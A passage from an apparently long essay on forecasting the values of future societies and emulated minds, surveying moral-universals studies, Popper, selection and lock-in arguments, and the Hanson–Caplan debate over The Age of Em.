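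Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). Coding the texts on the 196 added societies by hand would have taken too long, so they built a dictionary of words associated with each rule and had a computer count them. They checked this method against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the rules in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living.

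Word counts miss distinctions that a reader would notice. The word "brave" may appear in a sentence that praises courage or in one that mocks it, and the words are usually those of an outside observer writing in English. The small differences between foragers and farmers don't contradict Morris, because his claim is about how much inequality people accept. A word count can show that both groups talk about deference, but not that one group defers to an elder and the other to a king.

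### Shared rules and opposite conclusions

Almost everyone may agree that people should return favours and still disagree about who is owed one. The seven rules do not specify who belongs to the group, what a person may own, or which rule takes priority when two conflict. Both sides of the argument about slavery could therefore appeal to them. Slaveholders relied on respect for possession, and Parliament gave that rule enough weight to grant them £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output, in the 1833 abolition act. Abolitionists circulated a picture of a kneeling slave asking "Am I not a man and a brother?" to argue that slaves belonged to the group.

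Someone in 1750 who knew that people in every society praised all seven rules could not have deduced from this that slavery would end. The change was in whom the rules covered and how people ranked them, which these studies did not measure.

### How many societies are really separate

Agreement among 256 societies is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they may not be independent cases. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of some 350 peoples in 1888, the statistician Francis Galton asked how many had arrived at their customs independently, a question researchers still call *Galton's problem*. Two societies may share a rule because they descend from one earlier society, as many Pacific islanders do, or because one borrowed it from the other. Missionaries and colonial officials had also reached many of the 256 societies before anthropologists did, and may have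 introduced some of the shared rules.

By a standard formula, if every pair of societies has the same correlation *r*, then *n* societies give as much information about an average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a made-up correlation of 0.1, 60 societies are equivalent to 60 / 6.9, or about 8.7, independent ones, and 256 are equivalent to about 9.7. Adding 196 societies would therefore add the equivalent of about one independent society. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, and choosing societies from different cultural areas, as Curry and colleagues did in the first study, reduces them.

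Comparing human societies cannot remove the influence of what all humans share. Every society in the archive consists of the same species, with the same long childhood, the same need for help and much the same emotions. This helps when predicting the values of the next human society, which will share these traits. It is a problem only when predicting the values of beings with a different history, because all of humanity then provides only a single case.

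### How finely history predicts

The record supports forecasts about broad themes better than those about particular norms. Explorers who found an unknown farming kingdom in 1500 could have predicted with some confidence that its people praised courage and gratitude, deferred to superiors and gave men more power than women, but not what rules they had about food, dress or marriage.

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for close to a thousand years. The Japanese also grew rice, ranked men above women and borrowed their script and much of their philosophy from China, but they never adopted the custom. Knowing how each society fed itself would have helped a forecaster guess that women had low status in both, but not that one of them would bind women's feet or when it would stop. Figueroa and Fouka note that foot-binding faded in less than a hundred years.

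## Theories of which values arise and which spread

We have no records of how the values of ems or aliens have changed, so forecasting their values requires a theory of how values change. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no theory can predict the course of history, which would seem to rule out forecasting values too.

### Popper's argument

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because new knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. He argued that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it.

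New knowledge does affect values. For example, chastity lost much of its moral importance in Western countries from the 1960s, soon after the contraceptive pill went on sale. A forecaster in 1900 who couldn't have described the pill could still have predicted that people would care less about chastity if anyone invented reliable contraception. Popper's argument permits conditional predictions like this one, and he said that economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

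It also permits statistical predictions, because a forecaster can expect discoveries without knowing what they will be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that some discovery will overturn a trend in values. The trend then has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. These figures are only as reliable as the 2 per cent rate, which a forecaster would have to estimate from past disruptions, and a discovery could change how often disruptions occur.

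Popper's conclusion therefore holds for exact, unconditional forecasts of values that depend on new knowledge. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast like Inglehart's, which relied mainly on older Europeans dying and younger ones replacing them.

### Mapping the possible values

Danaher accepts that forecasters can rule out some futures but can never narrow them down to one. He wants them instead to map *axiological possibility space*, his name for the set of all possible value systems. A society moves through this space when its members start or stop treating something as good, change their view of which beings matter morally, or change their priorities. The causes can be intellectual, as when people notice that their beliefs conflict, or material, such as a new machine. Danaher expects each kind to influence the other.

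To explore the space, Danaher suggests that philosophers work out the logical options, as Christian List and Laura Valentini did for political freedom. In some theories, only actual interference in people's lives makes them less free, while in others the mere possibility of interference does too. Theories also differ on whether all interference counts or only unjustified interference. Combining the two distinctions gives four conceptions of freedom. Danaher suggests that researchers then use history, comparisons between cultures, experiments and computer models to find out what moves societies from one value system to another. He also recommends structured group work, because a lone author tends to follow a single technology to a single conclusion.

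To illustrate the approach, he adapts Morris's theory, replacing energy with intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve problems. He draws a triangle whose corners represent three imaginary societies. One relies on the intelligence of individuals and values freedom and responsibility. Another relies on groups and values solidarity and common ownership. The third relies on machines and values leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie inside the triangle, and technology moves them within it. Communication networks, for example, pull them towards the group corner.

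Danaher admits that the model is too simple and has only one technological cause. It also doesn't fully fit his claim that the values at each corner protect and strengthen the kind of intelligence that society relies on. This claim is plausible for freedom and individual problem-solving, but it is hard to see how a love of leisure would strengthen machine intelligence. The machine corner looks more like a guess about what people will want when they no longer need to work. Keynes made a similar guess, and so far most people have preferred more income to more leisure.

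### Which possibilities are realistic

Even a crude map would be enormous, because if a society could recognise or reject each of 20 goods, there would be more than a million possible lists before anyone ranked the goods on them. Danaher dismisses some possibilities as implausible, such as a world whose only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, but he offers only rough constraints on the rest. In *Future value change*, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster proposes a clearer test, which counts a possibility as *realistic* if it fits what people already know and has some positive support, such as a historical precedent or a known mechanism that could bring it about. Nothing people know strictly rules out the knee-scratching world, but it fails the test because it has no such support.

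Hopster also thinks that Danaher relies too heavily on a fixed list of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and money. Sustainability doesn't reduce to any of these, and it won wide support only in the late 20th century. Moral concerns can disappear too. Until the early 20th century, English people attached great moral importance to whether a child's parents were married, but few do now. Hopster therefore advises forecasters to ask which problems societies will face and which practices might gain or lose moral significance as a result. He also wants to know which signs precede a change, and whether moral disagreement is one of them, but says researchers have barely studied this.

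His test rules out absurd forecasts but not contradictory ones. Ems might care more about animals because they no longer have a motive to excuse farming, or less because they return to farmers' values. Both forecasts pass the test because both mechanisms are possible.

This may not trouble Hopster, who doubts that anyone can usefully estimate how likely particular changes in values are. He wants people to prepare for the dangerous ones, and takes climate science as his model. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that a major Atlantic current system would collapse this century. Hopster thinks planners should consider a collapse anyway, because it is realistic and would do great harm. He thinks engineers should likewise look for changes in values that would make their designs harmful, check whether those changes are realistic, and make the designs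 easy to adapt. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a change has a 10 or a 60 per cent chance of happening.

### Would reflection make people agree?

Some people expect that anyone who knew enough and thought about morality for long enough would reach much the same view. If they are right, forecasters could ignore a society's starting values and ask only where reflection leads, and this might work even for aliens.

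There are reasons to expect some convergence in moral views. Many moral disagreements depend on facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others depend on errors in reasoning. Better-informed people with highly capable AI advisers should have fewer disagreements of both kinds.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely even under fairly good conditions.

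They are not much reassured by existing agreement. People with very different moralities all want health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might then want a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want might find that life empty. Social pressure also produces some agreement. The Mormon Church dropped polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

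MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Whether this comparison is apt depends on whether anything pulls the walkers together. Suppose that each round of reflection moves a person's view by about one unit in a random direction along a line. After 1,000 rounds, the view will typically be about 32 units from where it started. But if each round also removes 5 per cent of the distance between the view and some shared answer, the view will typically stay within about three units of that answer, however long the person reflects. So even a weak pull would eventually produce rough agreement, if it pulled everyone towards the same answer.

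According to *moral realism*, there is such an answer, because some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the truth might strike most people as alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it.

If moral realism is false, people have less reason to converge on the same values. They may start with different intuitions and disagree about how to reflect, for instance about how much to trust a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. Even two people who were convinced that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of mind could have them. If two people had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions like these, they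 would have an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse require such detailed agreement because they think small moral mistakes could lose most of the future's value. A forecaster often needs less. If reflection reliably turned people against cruelty for its own sake, that would be worth predicting even if they never agreed on the best kind of pleasure.

Past moral progress is weak evidence that a pull exists, because present-day people judge progress by present-day values and would probably see it wherever history had led. Some of the causes of that progress may also stop working. Women and enslaved people campaigned for themselves, but chickens can't, and digital minds might not if their makers designed them never to complain. The surveys also show that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. This makes it harder to claim that convergence is already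 under way, though it doesn't show where reflection would lead, since most respondents haven't reflected much.

People would also have to want to act on their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who suspects that, after endless reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but who may well buy the partner a birthday present anyway. Great wealth might make people more generous, because another house adds little to the life of someone who already has ten. Yet by the essay's estimate, the world's billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year. And not everyone runs out of selfish uses for money, since a ruler who wants shrines to himself might always want more.

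In his essay series *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) argues that the moral truth might make no difference to what happens even if it exists. One of his reasons is that true values need not help their holders compete. A civilisation that discovered the truth and acted on it could lose out to one that cared only about expanding. This argument is strongest if competition lasts a long time and acting morally puts a civilisation at a disadvantage. It is weaker if a civilisation could agree on the truth before the competition began, or could compete first and act on the truth afterwards.

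### How selection changes values

Selection can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. It requires that people hold different values (variation), that they pass those values on (inheritance), and that some values do more than others to help their holders survive or grow in number or power. People can spread their values by having more children, getting rich, winning wars or persuading others, and employers could spread an em's values by choosing to copy that em.

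Small advantages in population growth add up over centuries. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population holds a value whose holders increase by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else increases by 1 per cent. After about 470 years, half the population will hold the value, and after another 470 years 99 per cent will. But if 1 per cent of the holders abandon the value every year, the advantage vanishes, since 1.02 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1.01.

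The Amish, a conservative Christian group, show both effects. There are about 400,000 of them in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years, because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. At that rate they would outnumber the present population of the United States in just under 200 years. This may not happen, because they could run out of farmland and a larger community might lose more of its children.

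In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about where such processes might lead. He feared that competitors who spent no time on jokes, games, art and friendship would eventually replace people who did. In another of his scenarios, minds running on computers hand over one mental task after another to more efficient programs, until nobody conscious is left. In both cases, civilisation would keep growing more complex, but without most of what people care about.

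Hanson's recent essays on *cultural drift* describe almost the opposite problem, in which selection is too weak. He argues that the world once had thousands of small, poor cultures, and that famine, disease and war tended to eliminate those with harmful customs. Now there are fewer cultures, wealth and peace protect them, and activists change their norms more quickly. Customs can therefore drift in directions that threaten a culture's survival before anything corrects them. His main example is falling birth rates. If the decline continues, he expects fertile, inward-looking groups like the Amish to replace the cultures that now dominate the world.

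Most rich countries have birth rates too low to maintain their populations, which is good evidence that selection isn't keeping current norms in line with reproduction. The evidence that cultures have become less varied is more mixed, because national values have recently moved apart on tolerance and obedience. Hanson could answer that birth rates have fallen even in countries that differ on both.

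The theory of drift does not predict which way values will move over the next century. For the distant future, however, Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that our descendants "will mainly value reproduction". The two claims are compatible, because drift can lead values away from reproduction for a few centuries before selection brings them back. Forecasts for the years 2100 and 10,000 may therefore need different theories.

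### Do expansionist values win?

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) applies selection to the values of space-faring civilisations. Buhler expects values that encourage expansion to be overrepresented among the civilisations that control the most resources. For instance, people who want to spread for its own sake should settle more planets than people who see settlement as pollution.

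Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Within a civilisation, the groups most eager to expand would gradually gain control of more resources. Between civilisations, the more expansionist ones would end up with more territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would have the greater effect, because it would have much more variation to work on, unless the civilisation's values had already become fixed. He also suspects that advanced AI would speed it up.

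Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how much difference it makes. A commenter on his essay replied that selection needs many different competitors and a long contest. The commenter thought the people now trying to control advanced AI are more power-hungry than average, but not drastically so. Another pointed out that, with good enough engines, even a mildly expansionist civilisation could travel at close to the speed of light. Keenness to expand would then add little speed, and small differences in speed don't matter much. If nothing got in the way, a civilisation that spread 1 per cent more slowly than its rival would settle a sphere with only about 3 per cent less volume, since 0.99³ is about 0.97. A civilisation that stayed at home would still have far less territory than either.

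The main reply to the thesis is that patient people with almost any values have the same reason to expand first. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argues that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive and gather resources, so evolution need not favour selfish people over generous ones. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

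Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 4 per cent of her fortune every year, so it grows by 1 per cent, while the other spends 1 per cent, so his grows by 4 per cent. After a century he owns about 95 per cent of their combined wealth. This kind of selection favours patience, whether he is saving to build hospitals or to spend the money on himself.

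Patience doesn't guarantee a good future because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, people can be extremely patient and completely misguided. Altruists may be more willing than others to save for the distant future, but so may religious and political fanatics. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument published by CLR, concludes that there is no principled way to give a precise probability that the future will be good, largely because too many unknown factors interact.

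Carl Shulman made a similar reply in 2012 with a story that Buhler finds thought-provoking but not decisive. Two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. The Locusts would overtake the Eudaimonians if the Eudaimonians stopped to build happy societies at every star, but the Eudaimonians could expand just as fast if they waited to build those societies until there was nothing left to claim.

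Their spacecraft would need to carry extra instructions about what to do after the race. Shulman suggests that these might slow the spacecraft by a trillionth, a loss of a hundredth of a light year over ten billion light years. He adds that the race can't go on for ever, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach.

### When competition leaves ultimate values alone

Whether Buhler's selection effect is stronger than the reply to it depends largely on whether a civilisation can postpone what it wants. If the Eudaimonians built happy societies as they expanded, and so grew 5 per cent less than the Locusts in each round of settlement, they would be only 8 per cent as large as the Locusts after 50 rounds.

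Postponing the societies would avoid this loss, but the settlers would have to remember why they were expanding. If each colony had a 1 per cent chance of losing the original aim in every round, only about 60 per cent of colonies would still have it after 50 rounds. Humans might well forget an aim they hadn't acted on for millions of years. Shulman expects machines to do much better, because they can correct errors by comparing stored copies of their instructions. If the chance of loss were one in a million per round, almost every colony would keep the aim.

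The table shows how a long race for territory would affect different aims, assuming that settlers remember them.

| What a civilisation wants | Can it expand first and do this later? | Likely result of the race |
|---|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible | Yes | Keeps up |
| Happy lives at every stage of settlement | No | Falls behind |
| Planets left untouched | No | Must give up either the race or the aim |
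| Pleasure for people alive now | No | Has little reason to enter |
| Expansion for its own sake | Nothing to postpone | Keeps up |

The reply is therefore right about a large group of values, including many that imply completely different uses of the universe, while Buhler is right about values that require spending resources now or forbid a step the race requires. One of his commenters mentions a civilisation that refuses to create suffering minds. It would lose only if creating them were necessary for the most advanced technology.

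The outcome also depends on whether it is easier to attack a star system or to defend it. If attack is easier, a civilisation that turns its resources to happiness will become an easy target. Its rivals would force it to keep competing, so selection would continue after all the territory had been claimed. If defence is much easier, the Eudaimonians can stop competing and enjoy what they have.

### How selection could stop

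Copying values faithfully makes selection among them more effective, because a faster-growing group then loses none of its members to other values. To stop selection, a civilisation would have to remove variation in values or prevent some values from spreading faster than others.

Bostrom proposed a *singleton* as a solution, meaning a single decision-making body powerful enough to set rules for everyone. It could tax or restrict ruthless competitors, so that people who spent time on art and friendship would not lose out. Less centralised coordination could have the same effect if all major powers agreed to fixed shares of territory and could enforce the agreement.

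In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how lock-in might happen, using a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman. Under this definition, powerful actors could end up with many different values before global value lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are unlikely to adopt any outside it. A locked-in society's values can still change within that set.

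He imagines, for example, a world government that wants to preserve its constitution. It trains an AI with at least human-level abilities to understand and enforce the constitution, and gives it control of the police and army. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As later versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. This would be like letting American judges ask the people who wrote their constitution what they meant.

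Other technologies could remove familiar causes of change. Rulers who didn't age could stay in power indefinitely, and parents or governments might be able to choose the next generation's values. Cohort replacement would then stop changing a society's values. A civilisation that had discovered everything it could would have no new knowledge to upset its plans, so Popper's premises would no longer apply to it. Its historians might be able to forecast its values with confidence, though people today, who lack its knowledge, could not.

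MacAskill adds that rulers wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. A government sure of holding power for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five periods, and it would almost certainly lose power eventually. But if the risk halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81 per cent.

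Lock-in would make values easier to predict once it had happened but could make them harder to predict beforehand, because a forecaster would have to know who would hold power at the critical time and what they would want. That could depend on a single war or election, much as Brown thinks British abolition depended on the loss of America.

Hanson doubts that lock-in would last for ever. He writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He agrees that a strong civilisation-wide government could stop evolution, but in *On Evolved Values* he warns that such a civilisation might slowly decay while keeping its old values. If star systems are easy to defend, the civilisation could still keep those values, but only in the territory it had claimed before the aliens arrived.

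## A detailed forecast of the values of emulated minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* is an unusually thorough attempt to apply theory to one imagined society. In the introduction, he explains that he assumes brain emulations exist and then applies what physicists, economists and other academics widely accept today, trying not to be creative. Where he has to fill in a detail, he picks either the most likely option or the simplest, so he usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He calls the results "educated and often weak guesses".

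Hanson starts with physics and engineering, moves on to economics, and ends with sociology and psychology. Most of his forecasts of values come late in this sequence, so mistakes in the earlier steps can affect them. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Andy Fitch reports that Hanson puts the chance of the whole forecast being accurate at less than one in a thousand. Each individual claim could still be likely to be right. If a book made 100 independent claims, each with a 93 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in 1,400.

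### From cheap copies to low wages

Much of the forecast depends on its argument about wages. Suppose a skilled worker earns $50 an hour, and an em who can do the same job costs $1 an hour in hardware and power. Anyone who runs another copy gains $49 an hour, so people keep adding copies until the wage is close to $1. If engineers had scanned only one suitable person, the copies could agree to hold out for more. Hanson estimates that such agreements become impossible once copies of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to ems' minds. Almost all wages would then fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em.

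Employers could copy the best workers as many times as they wanted, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, people as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He calls all the copies of one person a *clan*. With ten billion ems, the average clan would have ten million members, so one person's odd opinions could become a noticeable part of public opinion.

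Hanson's ems are poor but never hungry or ill. They live in beautiful virtual surroundings, and most of them work for at least half their waking hours to pay for their hardware. Many exist only briefly. A *spur* is a copy that an em makes for a task lasting a few hours. It then ends, or retires and runs much more slowly. Hanson thinks spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three and do most of the work.

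### What might change in ems' values

Oesterheld used the book to list about twenty ways in which ems' values might differ from ours. Some are nearly certain, such as ems rejecting the idea that a mind matters less because it runs on a computer. Others are tenuous. For example, he suggests that ems might be more compassionate because most would have no children, citing a study that linked thoughts of caring for children to bias against threatening outsiders.

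The argument that ems would care more about animals because they wouldn't need to farm them has a safe premise, but it also assumes that people drop a belief when they lose the motive for it. The history of whaling gives this assumption some support. Britain and the United States had stopped commercial whaling by the early 1970s, and both supported the worldwide ban that governments agreed in 1982. Japan and Norway, which still hunted whales, objected to the ban. But campaigners had also spent years trying to change British and American opinion, and ems might have no such campaigners.

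The weakest step is the assumption that the belief will fade along with its motive. An em would remember decades of eating meat and might still enjoy simulated steak, so it would still have a reason to excuse having eaten meat. Ems might also think about animals less, because they would rarely meet one. Oesterheld himself expects ems to have less money for good causes than today's elites do, so even ems who cared about animals might do little to help them.

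Ems' acceptance of short-lived copies, called spurs, depends on selection. An em who refused to make spurs would lose work to cheaper ems who agreed, so the population would come to consist of ems who didn't mind. This could happen even if the attitude were rare among humans. If one person in 10,000 would accept such a life, employers could choose from about 800,000 of today's eight billion people. But employers also want exceptional ability, and if only one person in a million is good enough at the work, there are only 8,000 candidates. Unless the two traits tend to go together, on average fewer than one of those candidates would also accept spurs, so employers couldn't select very strongly for both.

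Oesterheld then suggests that ems might come to regard the clan, rather than the individual, as what matters morally, much as some people care more about preserving a species than about the animals in it. This is a bigger leap, because employers would select for willingness to make spurs, which is compatible with many different moral views. Hanson expects an em deciding whether to end a spur to ask, "Do I want to remember this?" In a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he compares deleting a copy made a few hours earlier to erasing one of many copies of a program. An em could agree with him about its own spurs and still be horrified if someone deleted the last copy of a stranger.

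Most ems would also be middle-aged or older, because employers would copy workers at their most productive. Suppose an em spends 50 years growing up and training, and 10,000 copies of it then work for five years each. Together they live 50,000 years after age 50 and only 50 years before it. Oesterheld puts the typical age at around 40 to 50 or older, while Hanson puts it between 50 and a few centuries. Oesterheld notes that 50-year-olds tend to support war less than younger people, and that older people associate happiness more with feeling peaceful than with feeling excited.

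Nobody knows how much of this difference would survive copying. Some of it may reflect when today's 50-year-olds were born, and some may come from ageing bodies, grown-up children or a sense that time is running out. An em with a new virtual body and the prospect of an endless retirement might have none of these. There is also no data on what people value at the age of 200.

Oesterheld also infers that ems would care less about the suffering of others. He starts from Hanson's view that ems would rarely suffer because engineers could control their surroundings and even their brains, and adds that people who have suffered probably care more about suffering. But ems would remember their human lives, including the pain. People in rich countries have had anaesthetics since the 1840s and endure much less physical pain than their ancestors, yet they object more to cruelty. Wealth or education may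 explain the change, but it shows that sympathy can grow while pain declines.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and the critic quoted earlier, disputes the premise, asking why the owners of ems wouldn't use pain to make them work. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan answered on Econlib that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. One example doesn't show how employers would treat most ems. But if Caplan is right, Oesterheld's reasoning suggests that ems would care more about suffering.

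### Would poor ems think like farmers?

Hanson's broadest claim about values is that poverty would make ems more like farmers, by restoring the fear and social pressure that wealth has weakened. In the passage Oesterheld quotes, Hanson suggests that they would value religion, marriage, self-control and hard work more, and tolerance, art and self-expression less. They would also accept inherited rank more easily and be less troubled by violence towards foreigners, children, slaves and animals. In an earlier post, *Forage vs Farm Future*, he suggested that religious ems might more readily accept being deleted and replaced by a more efficient version.

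The claim conflicts with the argument that ems would care more about animals and with the inferences about age. Hanson writes that ems' poverty suggests more war, while their greater age suggests less. He also expects age to make ems more open, but associates farmers' values with less curiosity and less interest in novelty. To predict which effect would dominate, a forecaster would have to estimate the size of each, which Oesterheld's list does not do.

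Caplan objected that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He thought it more accurate to say that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he meant the link between nations' wealth and their culture, and that he had explained which kind of conservatism he had in mind. Caplan still thought the word would mislead readers, who usually take it to mean something else.

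Both could be right about the figures. Imagine two countries, one rich and one poor. Within each, people's incomes have no connection with their views, but 60 per cent of people in the rich country are socially liberal, against 20 per cent in the poor one. A survey would find no correlation within either country but a large difference between them. Since nearly all ems would be poor together, comparing countries is more relevant than comparing neighbours, so Caplan's objection matters little here. But the comparison doesn't show that poverty made the poor country conservative.

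A more serious problem is that Inglehart, whose surveys Hanson relies on, thinks people's basic values change little after they reach adulthood. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, most of whom would presumably have grown up in rich countries. If Inglehart is right, their ems would largely keep the values of a secure childhood even after their wages collapsed. Hanson thinks later scans would be of young people, but he also expects biological humans as a group to become rich, so many of those young people would have grown up secure too. Poverty might still change ems' values over subjective centuries, but no survey has followed anyone for that long.

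It is also hard to say how poor ems would be in the sense that affects values. Under Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 formula, a fall in income from $40,000 to $1,000 per person would lower a society's self-expression score by about 1.2 points, on an axis that runs from about −2 to +2. But people on $1,000 a year often worry about food and illness, and ems would not. Ems would still have good reason to feel insecure, because they stop running when nobody pays for their hardware. The formula can't show which of these facts matters more.

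Ems might also hold some farmers' values without the others. Hanson observes in *The Age of Em* that people in rich countries have moved towards foragers' values in some respects but behave like "hyper-farmers" at work, where they accept more domination and ranking than most farmers would have. Employers who copied disciplined, hard-working people would get ems who valued discipline and hard work, even if poverty had no effect on the ems' values. These ems might also tend to be married and religious, since Hanson associates both traits with productivity. But selecting for productivity gives little reason to expect ems who tolerate violence, since smarter people tend to be more cooperative and law-abiding, as Oesterheld notes.

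### Which people would employers copy?

Caplan expects employers to copy "robot-like" people, by which he means humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He argues on Econlib that most people would treat ems much like video game characters, so owners could keep them as slaves, and that docile slaves would make their owners more money.

Hanson agrees that employers would seek the most productive ems, but he thinks the best evidence about them comes from the most productive people today, who are not robot-like. He also points out that people already vary widely in how hard they work. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and social scientists still compare them with people today.

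The values of ems depend heavily on whether they could refuse work. Today's most productive people reached their positions in jobs they were free to leave, so we can infer less from them about workers who can't leave. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. But those who expected good treatment could be wrong, because they couldn't enforce a promise once someone else controlled the computer.

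If Caplan is right, several forecasts of ems' values fail. He sees no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, and he expects humans to own everything, including the ems. Ems' views on animals would then hardly matter, because their owners would decide what the economy produced. Predicting how such a civilisation would treat animals would require forecasting the values of rich biological humans.

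### Five random pages

Hanson thought that most of his book would still hold even if ems were docile. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to judge whether each forecast follows from standard academic theory, given his assumptions, rather than whether they believe the assumptions. He listed several forecasts that he thought didn't depend on docility, including low wages, the effect of traffic on the size of cities, and training one em and then copying it. None of these is about what ems would find good or bad, so even if they hold, Caplan's objection could still undermine the forecasts of values.

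Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan limited the draw to the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and published his verdicts in *Hanson's Predictions*. He agreed, for example, that firms could quickly displace rivals by copying their best teams whole. He rejected the forecast that members of large clans would feel secure in their identities, because he thought robot-like ems would identify with their owners. He concluded that Hanson was 80 per cent wrong, down from his earlier estimate of at least 90 per cent.

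Hanson counted again in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and found 23 quoted passages. He set aside two that he thought Caplan had misread, one where they disagreed only about a word, and one that Caplan couldn't judge. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19 and rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Six of those rejections depended on the premise that ems would be robot-like. Without it, Caplan would have rejected six of the 19, a little less than a third.

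Caplan chose pages at random, so he could not pick the weakest passages, which makes his test fairer than an ordinary hostile review. But with only 19 verdicts, even if they were independent, a rejection rate of 63 per cent in the sample would be compatible with a rate of about 40 to 80 per cent in those parts of the book. The true uncertainty is wider, because the verdicts come from only five pages and many share a premise. The test also measures how often Caplan agrees with Hanson rather than how often Hanson is right.

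Caplan's random draw also missed the pages most relevant to values. He drew pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336, while Oesterheld's quotations about ems' culture and farmers' values come from pages 322 to 328. If the parts Caplan drew from run to about 200 pages, five random pages had about a five in six chance of missing a seven-page passage.

### Groups of copies with the same values

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers another way competition could select ems. He imagines groups of related copies who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an em when it was most alert, run a copy for each short task, then delete that copy to make room for a fresh one. It could also train thousands of copies, each with a different method, and delete all but the best performer. Ems who feared deletion would resist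 both practices, so Shulman expects the groups to outcompete them.

Shulman allows that the members might hold different moral views. Some might think they survive as long as a similar copy does. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might see themselves as individuals but be willing to die for a cause, as soldiers are.

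The groups could also prevent their values from changing. If a group replaced each worker with a fresh copy of the same saved em before the worker's opinions had time to change, poverty would have little chance to give that worker a farmer's values. The group's values would depend mainly on whom it had saved and when. But a fresh copy knows nothing that happened after the save, so the group would need to update the saved em from time to time, and each update could change the group's values.

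Shulman's copy groups might be more willing to fight than Hanson's peaceful older ems. In Shulman's example, a power can destroy its enemy but will lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care mainly about themselves would see this as a 90 per cent chance of death. Members of a copy group could accept these losses, since the survivors could soon replace the dead.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that it is hard to share values on a large scale. Teams do it fairly well, but nations do it much less well. Copies that do different jobs also need to learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of the benefits more easily. An em could agree before copying itself that each copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its running costs.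 This would select for people who keep such agreements peacefully, but not necessarily for people devoted to a group.

### If governments intervene

If Oesterheld is right to expect more regulation than Hanson does, governments might set a minimum wage for ems, limit copying or ban the deletion of copies. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide coordination could keep wages up, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman adds that competition between countries would put pressure on governments to drop such rules. If an em economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed unrestricted copying could soon have far more money and weapons than its rivals.

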